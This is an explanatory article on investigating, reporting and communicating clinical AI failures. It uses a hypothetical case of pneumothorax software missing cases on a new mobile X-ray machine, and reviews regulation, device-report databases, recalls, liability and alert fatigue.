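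*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review process for clinical AI failures and lists what to keep: the input or prompt, the output, the user's role, the clinical context, the version, the logs and what the interface showed. For an image reader, the input is the exact file the software received, since the archived copy may have been processed differently. For a language model, it includes any hidden instructions and any documents that a search step supplied. A screenshot is also worth keeping because it can reveal a fault in the display. If the software flagged a pneumothorax but the warning was behind a closed tab, retraining the model won't fix the problem.

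Under this proposal, the clinician who spots the problem records the clinical facts, including what a safe output would have been. Investigators add the technical details, such as the configuration, how actual use compared with approved use, and whether existing monitoring should have caught the event. They can finish a review without all these details, but they record a missing log or an unknown version as a weakness that someone has to fix. The rule is realistic because some suppliers of AI scribes don't disclose version numbers.

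*The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* forbid manufacturers from altering a device during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause, unless they tell the government first. A quick software patch could easily have that effect, so the hospital should ask the supplier in writing to keep the failed version available.

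### Confirming the anomaly and finding its extent

Suppose the hypothetical hospital's software fails to flag an obvious pneumothorax. The X-ray came from a mobile machine that staff began using at patients' bedsides six weeks ago.

An expert who hasn't seen the software's output re-reads the X-ray to confirm the miss, and the investigator looks for a CT scan or a chest drain that settles the diagnosis. The investigator also reruns the stored file through the same software version. If the software flags it this time, the fault probably lies in how the image first reached the software.

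A language model may give a different answer on each run, so one repeat without the error proves little. If dangerous advice appears in two of 20 runs, it could appear about 100 times in 1,000 uses. If it appears in none of the 20, the true rate could still be as high as about 15%, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to audit samples with no errors found.

To find the extent, the hospital uses radiology reports, CT scans and drains to identify every known pneumothorax from those six weeks.

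| Hypothetical six weeks | X-rays | Confirmed pneumothoraces | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mobile machine | 600 | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| All other machines | 1,700 | 34 | 31 | 91% |

The 12 cases include the one that started the investigation. The investigator should exclude it when testing whether the machine affects sensitivity, because nobody would have looked at this machine without it. The AI flagged 5 of the remaining 11. If its true sensitivity were 90%, the chance of five or fewer flags would be about 0.03%. Bad luck would be an unlikely explanation even if the investigator had compared 20 machines and wards before finding this one.

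The hospital then needs a look-back, a review of past patients the fault may have affected. The software and the radiologist may both have missed a pneumothorax on some of the roughly 570 mobile X-rays that the software didn't flag, so someone should re-read all of them.

Other hospitals may have the same problem. The Royal College of Radiologists runs a registry that a department can use to find other NHS trusts with the same product. The College also suggests that departments ask suppliers, before anything goes wrong, whether they collate incidents from all their sites and tell customers about them.

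### Tracing the cause

The table links the anomalous result to the mobile machine but doesn't show the cause. Patients who have X-rays in bed are often lying down, which makes a pneumothorax harder for anyone to see. The new machine may also process its images differently.

The hospital can separate these explanations by changing only the image processing. It takes the raw data for the 12 X-rays, applies the old machine's processing and runs the software again. If the software now flags ten of the 12, the processing must explain most of the misses, because the patients and their positions are the same. The investigator should also repeat the test with some normal X-rays, because software that now flags nearly everything could also flag ten of the 12.

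The technical cause is only part of the explanation. Mui and colleagues warn against assuming that either the AI or the clinician must be to blame, and ask reviewers to trace where risk entered or spread along the whole path from patient to outcome. In this case, nobody told the person responsible for the AI that a new machine was coming, and the weekly flag rate combined all machines. Recalibration alone would leave the hospital just as vulnerable the next time it buys a machine.

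### Judging harm

The software missed seven pneumothoraces on the mobile X-rays. Suppose radiologists reported all seven, five within an hour and two after nine hours. The two were delayed because the software moves flagged scans to the top of the reading list, which pushes unflagged scans down. One of those two patients became severely breathless and needed an emergency drain.

The five prompt reports were near misses, failures that could have harmed a patient but were caught or had no effect. They belong in the record because they have the same cause as the case that did harm.

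The length of the two patients' delay depends on the comparison. Without any software, radiologists would have read the scans in order of arrival, perhaps after two hours, so using the tool added about seven hours. If the software had worked, they would have read the scans within minutes, so the fault added nearly nine hours. The nine-hour figure measures the fault's effect on these patients, and the hospital can use the seven-hour figure to help decide whether it is better off with the tool.

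A correct output can also do harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin give the example of a threshold that finds more cases but sends so many people to a specialist clinic that everyone waits longer. A reviewer who checks only whether each output was right would miss this harm.

### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | The errors are few and minor, and the cause is unclear | It drags on, unless someone sets a date for a decision |
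| Recalibration | The model still ranks patients well, but its threshold or probabilities are off | The new threshold works only on the cases used to choose it |
| Restriction | The fault affects one machine, patient group or use | Staff assume the tool still covers the excluded cases |
| Rollback | The fault began with a software update | The old version has faults of its own, or the supplier no longer offers it |
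| Suspension | Serious harm is possible and the fault is widespread or unexplained, or the audit plan's hard stop applies | Staff have come to rely on the tool |

The hypothetical hospital should restrict the tool, for example by no longer sending it mobile X-rays and having radiologists read them first, until the supplier has recalibrated the software for the new machine and the hospital has tested it. In the Royal College of Radiologists' case of the child whose brain bleed went unreported for hours, the department similarly kept the software for adults and moved every child's head scan to the top of the list.

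Suspending the software everywhere would be simpler, but radiologists could miss cases that it would have caught. In the hospital's shadow-mode audit of 10,000 X-rays, the software found ten pneumothoraces that the radiologists had missed. At about 20,000 X-rays a year, a three-month suspension could leave around five more patients undiagnosed. A hospital that didn't know the cause of the anomaly might reasonably accept that risk.

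According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, who runs the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, urged hospitals to decide who has the authority to act on anomalous results before they introduce a tool. The article distinguishes between overriding a single result, suspending the tool across a unit and deciding that it is safe to restart. The restart decision is easy to neglect. Before restarting the tool, the hospital should at a minimum rerun the failed cases, along with new ones that the supplier hasn't seen. A committee that meets monthly can approve a restart but is far too slow to order a suspension.

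### Two review frameworks

Mui and colleagues model their process on the surgical morbidity and mortality conference, where surgeons review deaths and complications without assigning personal blame. The process has five steps: detecting the event, recording it in a standard form, preserving evidence, reviewing it with people from several professions, and tracking the corrective action. Every review ends with a named owner and a timeline. Reviewers also classify each case in four parts so that they can compare it with others. One of the paper's examples concerns methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients usually take once a week and that can kill if taken daily.

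| Part | Methotrexate example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The patient's old records gave no schedule, and her pill bottle said "daily" |
| Mechanism | The model trusted the bottle and missed the hazard |
| Clinical pathway | It recommended a daily refill, which could have poisoned her |
| Corrective action | An automatic check on how often patients take methotrexate, and a pharmacist's review of risky refills |

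The researchers had told the model to name any missing information that a recommendation depended on, but it didn't. An automatic check is therefore a better remedy than adding another instruction to the prompt.

The "mechanism" is the weakest part of the classification, because reviewers may infer it from the output alone. The model may have relied on the bottle's label, or it may have failed to identify daily methotrexate as dangerous regardless of the label. A reviewer could test this by removing any mention of the bottle from the prompt and rerunning it several times.

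Two reviewers classified five such cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but this is weak evidence that the scheme is reliable. The reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, and the cases came from prompting two language models rather than from real incidents. Two reviewers who disagreed 10% of the time would still have a 12% chance of agreeing on all 20 (0.9²⁰), if the classifications were independent.

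Sebin and Karaman Sebin start with how a fault progresses rather than with the meeting that reviews it. They divide this progression into five stages, each with its own warning signs and responses. The table applies the stages to the missed pneumothoraces.

| Stage | Hypothetical case | Reason to escalate | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream vulnerability | A new machine processes images differently | An unexplained shift in the data | Hold deployment and revalidate |
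| AI behaviour | The software misses seven of 12 pneumothoraces | Performance falls below the local limit | Restrict, roll back or suspend |
| Human response and workflow | Radiologists read unflagged scans last | Staff rely on the tool unsafely | Redesign the workflow and retest |
| Decision or system effect | Two patients wait nine hours | Care is meaningfully delayed | Change the threshold or add capacity |
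| Harm | One patient needs an emergency drain | A serious or repeated event | Contain, report, correct or withdraw |

The pathway helps reviewers see where someone could have stopped the fault from harming patients. If radiologists had read every scan within an hour, no patient would have waited nine hours, even though the software would have been just as bad. The pathway also applies to faults that appear only across many cases. A morbidity and mortality review can miss these faults because it needs a case to discuss, and a biased model may never produce one that looks unusual.

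A hospital could use the pathway to guide the discussion, and use the review process to make sure somebody acts on it. Nobody has yet shown that either reduces harm.

### Who has to report, and when

The main legal duty falls on manufacturers.

| Place | What the manufacturer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is necessary to prevent substantial harm to public health |
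| Great Britain | A serious incident: one that led, or might have led, to death, a serious decline in someone's health or a serious public health threat | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline; 2 for a public health threat |
| European Union | Serious incidents, defined in much the same way | The same as in Great Britain |

In Great Britain and the EU, these time limits are maximums. A manufacturer must report immediately once it has established a likely link between its device and the incident.

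#### United States

The federal rules also apply to importers and hospitals, as Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. It may report malfunctions but doesn't have to. In the hypothetical case, an American hospital would have to report the patient who needed the emergency drain. It could legally leave the other six misses unreported, even though together they are better evidence of the fault than any single case.

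#### Great Britain

The surveillance regulations came into force on 16 June 2025, as BSI's *Great Britain's Updated Post-Market Surveillance Requirements Now in Force* confirms. This fits the legislation, which ministers made in December 2024 to take effect six months later. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance wrongly gives 1 October 2024, the start date of the separate rules on software registers. The error could matter in a dispute, because the regulations cover only devices that manufacturers put on the market or into service from the commencement date.

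The manufacturer's deadline for reporting an incident to the regulator runs from the day the manufacturer becomes aware of it. If the hospital takes two months to tell the manufacturer, the regulator may not hear about the incident for two and a half months.

Hospitals can avoid that delay by reporting to the regulator themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the Yellow Card scheme, through which anyone can report a problem with a medicine or device. The College tells departments to report adverse incidents through Yellow Card or their hospital's incident system, whether or not the supplier is involved. It suggests asking the supplier for the software version, device identifier and error logs for the report. Departments should also discuss AI errors at their regular radiology learning meetings.

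A manufacturer that decides to correct a device already in use has to send the MHRA a report and a draft field safety notice before it acts, unless the correction is urgent. The notice, which then goes to users, identifies the device and explains the risk.

#### European Union

The EU's medical device rules, which still apply in Northern Ireland, also require field safety notices. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI, a category that includes many medical devices. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is meant for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

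The delay changes little for incident reports. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves the reporting of most incidents involving medical devices to the device rules and adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. The Act will matter more for evidence, because hospitals that use high-risk AI will have to keep its logs for at least six months.

### Why bias and drift don't fit "malfunction"

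A stent that breaks has plainly malfunctioned. Babic and colleagues ask whether a model has also malfunctioned when it gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease the patient turns out not to have. Nobody can tell from one patient, because an 80% chance of disease is also a 20% chance of no disease. If only 30 of 100 patients given an 80% chance have the disease, the model is badly wrong, but no report about a single patient would show it.

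Bias raises the same difficulty. Suppose the pneumothorax software misses 10 of 100 pneumothoraces in men and 30 of 100 in women. The bias accounts for 20 of the misses in women, but nobody can tell which 20. Each miss looks like an ordinary error, so a hospital that reported all 30 separately would still not have reported the bias.

Drift is even harder to report because the software may be working as designed while the patient population changes. Babic and colleagues point out that the FDA's system has no category for this.

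The paper suggests that manufacturers file a quarterly update whenever they change the training data or the conditions of use, along with checks on whether similar patients get similar results. It also favours labels, like those on food, that describe the patients whose data were used to train and test a device. These ideas would help with changes the manufacturer knows about. But the paper acknowledges that a manufacturer may not know when a hospital has bought a new X-ray machine or started to treat different patients. Hospitals would therefore have to report too.

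British law is a better fit because its definition of an "incident" includes a deterioration in performance and an erroneous diagnostic result that informs treatment. Manufacturers must also choose a statistical method for detecting a significant rise in incidents and report such trends. Drift arguably counts as a deterioration in performance. A model that was biased from the start hasn't deteriorated, so a hospital would have to rely on the model's individual wrong results or argue that the design is inadequate. The wording on deterioration also applies only when the device is used according to its instructions, so it may not cover the child's scan that went to software for adults.

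A hospital that finds a pattern of errors should include the data showing it, even if the form doesn't ask for them. An investigator can learn far more from a table showing that the software caught five of 12 pneumothoraces on one machine and 31 of 34 on the others than from seven separate accounts of missed diagnoses.

### What the US database contains

The FDA collects device reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. The reports described malfunctions in 857 cases (91%), injuries in 84 and deaths in two.

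The reports are unevenly distributed. The paper states that more than 98% of them came from fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Its table contradicts the 98% figure. The four most-reported types of product account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%, and four devices can't have produced more than that.

A laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a home blood glucose monitor (275) still account for 63% of the total. Software that moves suspicious scans up a radiologist's list, the kind in the hypothetical case, had two reports. Since most authorised AI devices are for radiology, the database contains little about the tools that most hospital auditors worry about.

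Many reports lack basic facts.

| Field | Missing in reports on AI devices | Missing in device reports generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The paper's counts for the second row come to 65% rather than 73%.) Without a location, nobody can check whether one hospital's patients or scanners explain a cluster of failures.

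The report categories of death, injury and malfunction are also unreliable. Both reported deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither family indicated that the device was to blame. In one injury report, a heart scan analysis had missed a patient's disease, but the company traced the error to a human analyst. Some of the glucose monitor's reported malfunctions were user errors, such as using expired test strips.

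A device with few reports can still have serious problems. One system that monitors patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

### Recalls

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), typically about 15 months after authorisation. In the United States, a recall can be either a correction, such as a software fix, or a removal from the market.

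Much of the risk may come from hardware. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of standalone software. The overall recall rate of 4.8% is therefore a poor guide for a hospital buying a program to read X-rays.

Recalls were less common among devices with a clinical performance study (2.6%) than among those without one (7.8%) or with no information about one (7.2%). According to the abstract, missing information was linked to a higher likelihood of recall. But after adjustment for other features, the estimated hazard of recall for devices with missing information was 1.39 times as high, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. The researchers set a low threshold for evidence of higher risk, a probability of at least 80% under their model.

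Problems with how people used a device were a stronger warning sign. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such problems on record. The estimated hazard of recall was 3.33 times as high, but the interval (0.97 to 10.71) again just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

The researchers searched MAUDE and the field safety notices from 18 European countries and found nothing in either source about 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled. Matching by product name may have missed some reports, but a hospital that found no complaints about a product in these sources would have learned little about whether the product was safe.

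### Why these counts give no rate of harm

A regulator can't calculate a rate of harm from MAUDE alone, because it doesn't contain how often people use each device or what share of harmful failures they report. The table shows how misleading the number of reports can be.

| Hypothetical | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of harm | 40 | 4 |
| Scans read | 2,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Reports per million scans | 20 | 200 |
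| Share of harmful failures that anyone reports | 50% | 5% |
| Harmful failures per million scans | 40 | 4,000 |

Product A has ten times as many reports as Product B but causes harm a hundredth as often. It may have more reports because more hospitals use it and its maker reports diligently. Babic and colleagues suggest that diligent reporting may explain why the two leading products appear so often.

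Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, in which 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses. People are much more likely to report a failure that hurt a patient, so these percentages don't show how often failures cause harm or how common harm is relative to near misses.

AI probably makes under-reporting worse. If a missed pneumothorax heals without anyone noticing it, nobody will file a report. Babic and colleagues add that doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it, which isn't a reportable event.

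A hospital can estimate the rate of harm better than the national database can because it has its own logs. The software read 600 X-rays from the mobile machine and one patient was harmed, a rate of one in 600. With a single event, the 95% interval runs from about one in 24,000 to one in 110, so the hospital still knows very little about the true rate. Hospitals could narrow the interval by pooling their figures. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that incident reports include the number of uses wherever possible.

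### ECRI's reporting network

In August 2026, ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network to AI. The network has taken confidential reports about medical devices since 1972. Anyone in healthcare can now use it to report a suspected AI error, including one that staff caught in time. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and issue public hazard reports about serious risks.

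ECRI's voluntary reporting network covers some of what the FDA's system misses. Clinicians can report a strange output without deciding whether it counts as a malfunction or whether the software is legally a medical device. The second point is important for AI scribes, the AI tools that respondents to an ECRI survey encountered most often. But a report to ECRI doesn't replace one that the law requires.

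In that survey of 124 people, mostly managers in quality, safety and risk, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. These aren't rates of harm either, because respondents' hospitals may differ widely in how often they use AI. The 35% who were unsure is a more telling figure, because most respondents were responsible for quality, safety or risk.

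ECRI is also working on the missing denominators. In November 2026, Schabacker said that the FDA had contracted it to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. According to Health Data Management, ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and Schabacker gave no timetable.

### Who is responsible

When a patient sues over a fault in an AI tool, the law is unsettled on who should pay. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) describes AI as outpacing malpractice law and suggests that the standard of care may come to include AI. A doctor could then face criticism for ignoring a tool as well as for following it.

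In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, set out how responsibility for clinical AI should be divided among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy it, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. The AMA also criticises indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which decide who covers the cost of a claim. Its central argument is that doctors shouldn't have to be the ones who prevent AI from harming patients when much of its development and deployment is beyond their control, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

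The principle that responsibility should follow control is reasonable, although the AMA has an obvious interest in it and the AMA's framework isn't law. Two weeks later, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported on doctors' efforts to gain legal protection. Sebin and Karaman Sebin divide responsibility similarly from a safety perspective, with developers answering for the data, version control and known limits, and hospitals for local testing, monitoring and incident response. Clinicians need the time and authority to override a result before anyone can fairly blame them for accepting it.

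In the hypothetical case, the radiologists did little wrong, since they read the scans in the order the system gave them. But the hospital connected a new machine without testing the software on that machine's images. The supplier may share the blame if it hadn't warned customers that image processing affects the results. A contract that made the hospital cover every claim would give the supplier less reason to issue such a warning.

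A hospital has more influence over the terms of its contract with a manufacturer before it signs than after an incident. Besides reviewing the indemnification clause, it should check whether the contract requires the manufacturer to announce updates, keep old versions, supply logs and help with investigations. Without these requirements, the hospital may be unable to show who was at fault for an error.

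Fear of a lawsuit can also make staff reluctant to speak openly in a review. Mui and colleagues note that in the United States, the law may protect review material as confidential if the hospital produces it within a qualifying patient-safety system. They intend the review to run alongside regulatory reporting, so the hospital must still file the reports the law requires.

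## What to tell clinicians

Clinicians need one message about an AI tool's weaknesses before they start using it, another when someone discovers a new fault, and another when a particular result looks doubtful.

| Message | Who sends it | When | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing limits | The manufacturer writes them down; the hospital adds its own settings and trains staff | Before first use, when new staff join, and after any significant change | Suitable patients and scans, the findings it looks for, accuracy by patient group, known weak spots, when to override it |
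| Fault notice | The person responsible for the AI at the hospital | As soon as staff need to act differently, even if nobody knows the cause | Tool and version, dates, affected patients, what is known and unknown, what to do now, whom to contact |
| Case warning | The software, or an auditor by phone | Before anyone acts on the result, or at once if somebody already has | The patient and the result, the reason for doubt, the next step |

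A manufacturer's field safety notice doesn't replace the hospital's own, because the manufacturer doesn't know which wards use the affected machine or whom staff should call.

### Standing limits

The Royal College of Radiologists wants suppliers to teach staff which patients and scan types a tool is approved for, what it detects and where it tends to go wrong. For example, a product might miss lung nodules next to the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. Suppliers should put the main points on a model card, a short summary of the tool's specifications. Ideally, staff would also use a simulation to practise overriding wrong results.

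On the Canadian PACS-AI platform, clinicians can't see a model's results until the model has a card listing its intended use, eligible patients, performance by subgroup, calibration, known failures and the date of its last revalidation. When Kadoury and colleagues checked the models on their platform, they found a card that listed the wrong type of scan. A hospital should therefore compare a supplier's card with the software it has installed.

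US rules require developers of certified health-records software to supply this kind of information for predictive tools that come with it, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. But *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, from the federal office in charge of the rules (ASTP/ONC), proposes removing the model card requirement. Hospitals that want a card would do well to ask for one in the contract.

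### How a known limit became a delay

In the College's hypothetical case of a child with a brain bleed, the software moved abnormal head CTs to the top of the on-call radiologist's list, but only for adults. This limit was known, but not to the people who needed to know about it, and a delay built up in stages.

| What happened | What could have prevented the delay |
|---|---|
| Children's scans went to the same list as adults' scans | A separate list, or a rule that moves children's scans to the top |
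| The radiographer saw the bleed but assumed the software would flag it | Training for radiographers, and a rule that they phone the radiologist about any critical finding |
| The software didn't prioritise the scan | A label such as "Not assessed by AI: patient under 18" |
| The radiologist found the bleed several hours later | A routine check that urgent scans have moved up the list |

The software may have left this child worse off than no software would have, because a radiographer who wasn't relying on it might have phoned the radiologist. Radiographers don't read the AI's results, so a hospital could easily leave them out of the training, but in this case the radiographer was the only person who both saw the bleed and could have raised the alarm in time.

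It isn't clear from the case whether the software examined the scan and missed the bleed or never assessed it, and staff looking at the list couldn't have told either. PACS-AI displays the reason when a model doesn't run. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* similarly recommends that, if a model can't produce a risk score, the screen should give the reason instead of showing a default low risk.

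The department afterwards moved every child's head scan to the top of the list, which is a better remedy than a reminder because it works even if the radiographer has never heard of the restriction. The College also tells hospitals to get written confirmation of which patients a tool is suitable for. It cites a study in which it was unclear whether 41% of devices were suitable for children.

### A model notice

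The fault with the mobile X-ray machine was new, so no model card could have covered it. The hypothetical hospital might send this notice on the day it confirms that the software is missing pneumothoraces on that machine's images. The product name is invented.

| | Pneumothorax software may miss cases on X-rays from the new mobile machine |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | ChestFlag 4.2 |
| Dates | X-rays taken since 5 October 2026. We sent this notice on 16 November and will update it by 18 November. |
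| Affected patients | Anyone who had a chest X-ray on the new mobile machine, about 600 X-rays in all |
| What we know | The software flagged 5 of 12 confirmed pneumothoraces on this machine, and 31 of 34 on all the others. Two reports were nine hours late. |
| What we don't know | The cause, and whether any earlier X-rays show a pneumothorax that nobody has reported |
| What to do now | Radiographers: phone the duty radiologist if you suspect a pneumothorax. Radiologists: read this machine's X-rays first. Ward staff: don't treat an unflagged X-ray as clear. If a patient is breathless, call the duty radiologist. |
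| What hasn't changed | Use the software as usual for other machines. |
| Contact | About a patient: duty radiologist, extension 2210. About the software: AI safety lead, extension 2234. |

The notice leaves out the most likely cause, image processing, because nobody has tested it yet. If staff read that the problem was image processing, they might assume a technician could fix it by the afternoon. The notice also promises an update by a specific date, because without one people will either phone to ask or assume the problem has gone away.

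### When to warn before the cause is known

If the software had been working normally, it would have missed about one of the 12 pneumothoraces on the mobile machine instead of seven, so the fault causes roughly one extra miss a week. If the supplier takes four weeks to find the cause and the hospital waits, the software will probably miss four more patients than it normally would, and about one of them will face a long delay. If the hospital warns clinicians early, radiologists will have to read about 14 mobile X-rays a day ahead of other scans, which is a small burden even if the alarm turns out to be false.

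More generally, let *p* be the chance that the fault is real, *L* the harm from waiting if it is, and *C* the cost of a needless warning. Warning is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If waiting would be nine times as bad as a needless warning, the hospital should warn once the chance of a real fault exceeds 10%. Nobody can measure *L* and *C* exactly, but the formula shows why a hospital that demands near-certainty usually waits too long.

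Not every miss deserves a notice. The software misses about 20 pneumothoraces every six months when it is working normally, so reporting each one would send clinicians a notice every nine days and give them nothing new to do. After a single miss, the investigator should spend a few hours checking other cases from the same machine. In the hypothetical case, what this check finds is enough to justify a notice.

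A notice also wouldn't help much if the disagreement rate rose from 3% to 8%, the College's example of a reason to increase monitoring before anyone knows the cause. The rise alone doesn't show which patients are at risk or what ward staff should do differently. But a single case can justify an immediate notice if it reveals a fault that is bound to recur, such as software attaching results to the wrong patients.

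#### Alert fatigue

Needless warnings can make clinicians less likely to act on later ones. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York who received about 1.27 million reminders, for example about vaccines or tests. More than a quarter were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats.

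If a clinician accepts 20% of reminders, which was about typical, a similar clinician who got two more reminders per visit would accept about 10% by these estimates (20% × 0.7²). The study compared clinicians with one another, so it can't prove that extra reminders caused the difference. Clinicians who received more drug-safety alerts accepted more reminders. Also, ignoring a reminder isn't always a mistake.

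It is less clear that people tire of an alert simply because it is old. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no steady decline in responses. They cite an earlier study in which responses to clinical trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. At two US medical centres, clinicians overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*.

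Most of this evidence concerns simple reminders rather than AI, but newer studies have similar findings. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts, and staff sometimes turned alarms off. Participants in focus groups at the Texas Medical Center said that a poorly validated sepsis model had caused alarm fatigue and could also reduce trust in later AI tools (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*).

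A hospital should send a fault notice only to staff who deal with the affected patients, replace it when there is new information, and withdraw it when the fault is fixed. A pop-up on every mobile X-ray would appear about 100 times a week, though there would be only around two pneumothoraces. Changing the order in which the X-rays are read protects the same patients without interrupting anyone.

Timing matters for warnings about single cases. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. A warning about a doubtful scan would probably help more just before the radiologist signs the report.

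### When a clinician disagrees with the AI

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) examine three candidates for a general rule about whom a clinician should believe, and argue that no such rule exists.

| Rule | Reason for it | Their objection |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the AI | It can draw on far more cases than one clinician | It may lack what the clinician learns from seeing and talking to the patient |
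| Overrule the AI | A human stays in control and responsible | Guidelines don't specify when to overrule, and the hospital may lose the benefit of the AI |
| Ask another clinician | Two people can exchange reasons and share responsibility | It takes time, and the second clinician may suggest yet another treatment |

Pozzi and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient who is 75, has a small blood clot in the lung and has previously had bleeding in the gut. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient. Both choices are cautious, since the full dose guards against harm from the clot and monitoring avoids adding to the risk of bleeding. The doctor might reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither had suggested at first. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't have one standard protocol for all disagreements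 between doctors and AI, since these can arise from different evidence, different views of the risks or different values.

This argument is most convincing for treatment decisions. It is less convincing for a diagnosis such as pneumothorax, which a CT scan can often confirm or rule out. The objection to overruling is also rather weak, because the guidelines they quote mostly require that clinicians be *able* to override the AI, not that clinicians do so whenever they disagree. Their example of harm from a human overruling a computer is a roller-coaster crash, and they acknowledge that medical examples are scarce.

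The second-opinion rule comes from Kempt and Nagel, who proposed in 2022 that a doctor should consult a colleague whenever the AI's diagnosis contradicts their own. In a published reply, Jongsma and Sand pointed out that agreement needs scrutiny too, because the doctor and the AI may both be wrong. Reviewing only disagreements misses these shared errors, just as it does in an audit.

Studies of who is right when clinicians and AI disagree also give little support to a fixed rule. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on children with brittle bone disease. At least five radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76. This count favours the radiologists because it includes only cases where most of them agreed with each other. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by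 Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, the AI was right in about 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior doctors.

A hospital's own audit is a better guide. In the hypothetical shadow-mode audit, the software found ten pneumothoraces that were otherwise missed but also raised 490 false alarms, so it would not be sensible to always defer to it or always ignore it. Giving all 500 of these X-rays a second look would mean reviewing about 19 a week.

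A clinician who disagrees with the AI could follow this routine:

1. Check that the result belongs to this patient and the current scan, and that the tool is suitable for the patient.
2. Look again at what the AI flagged, and consider what information it didn't have.
3. If another test or a colleague could settle the question in time, use them.
4. Otherwise, act on clinical judgement, preferably in a way that is easy to change, and set a time to reassess.
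5. Record the disagreement and the reason for the decision.

#### What to record

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises clinicians to document their reasons for following an AI recommendation as well as for overriding one. It also tells organisations to record which version of the tool was in use. If there is a claim, one question may be whether staff disregarded the tool's known limits. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article that reports the first negligence claims to identify AI as a possible factor.

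The record can be as short as "ChestFlag 4.2 flagged left pneumothorax at 14:10. Appearance is a skin fold. Repeat X-ray at 14:40 clear. No drain." For routine cases, a menu of reasons such as "poor image" or "finding already known" may be enough. The hospital shouldn't treat a high override rate as proof that the software or the staff are at fault, since clinicians may have good reasons to override.

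If clinicians must give a written reason only when they override the AI, accepting its answer becomes the easy option. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst when the AI calls it highly suspicious. A doctor who overrides the AI has to document and justify not doing a biopsy, and risks a lawsuit if the AI was right. For serious decisions, a hospital can reduce this pressure by asking for an equally brief reason whether the clinician accepts or overrides the AI's answer.

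Clinicians can't be relied on to catch an AI system's errors, even with better records. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) recommended that contracts specify what suppliers and hospitals must each do to control risks, partly so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden.

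### What to show when a single result is doubtful

The most useful warning is a fact the clinician can check, such as "patient under 18" or "side view missing". When no such fact is available, the hospital has to choose between a confidence flag and an explanation such as a heat map.

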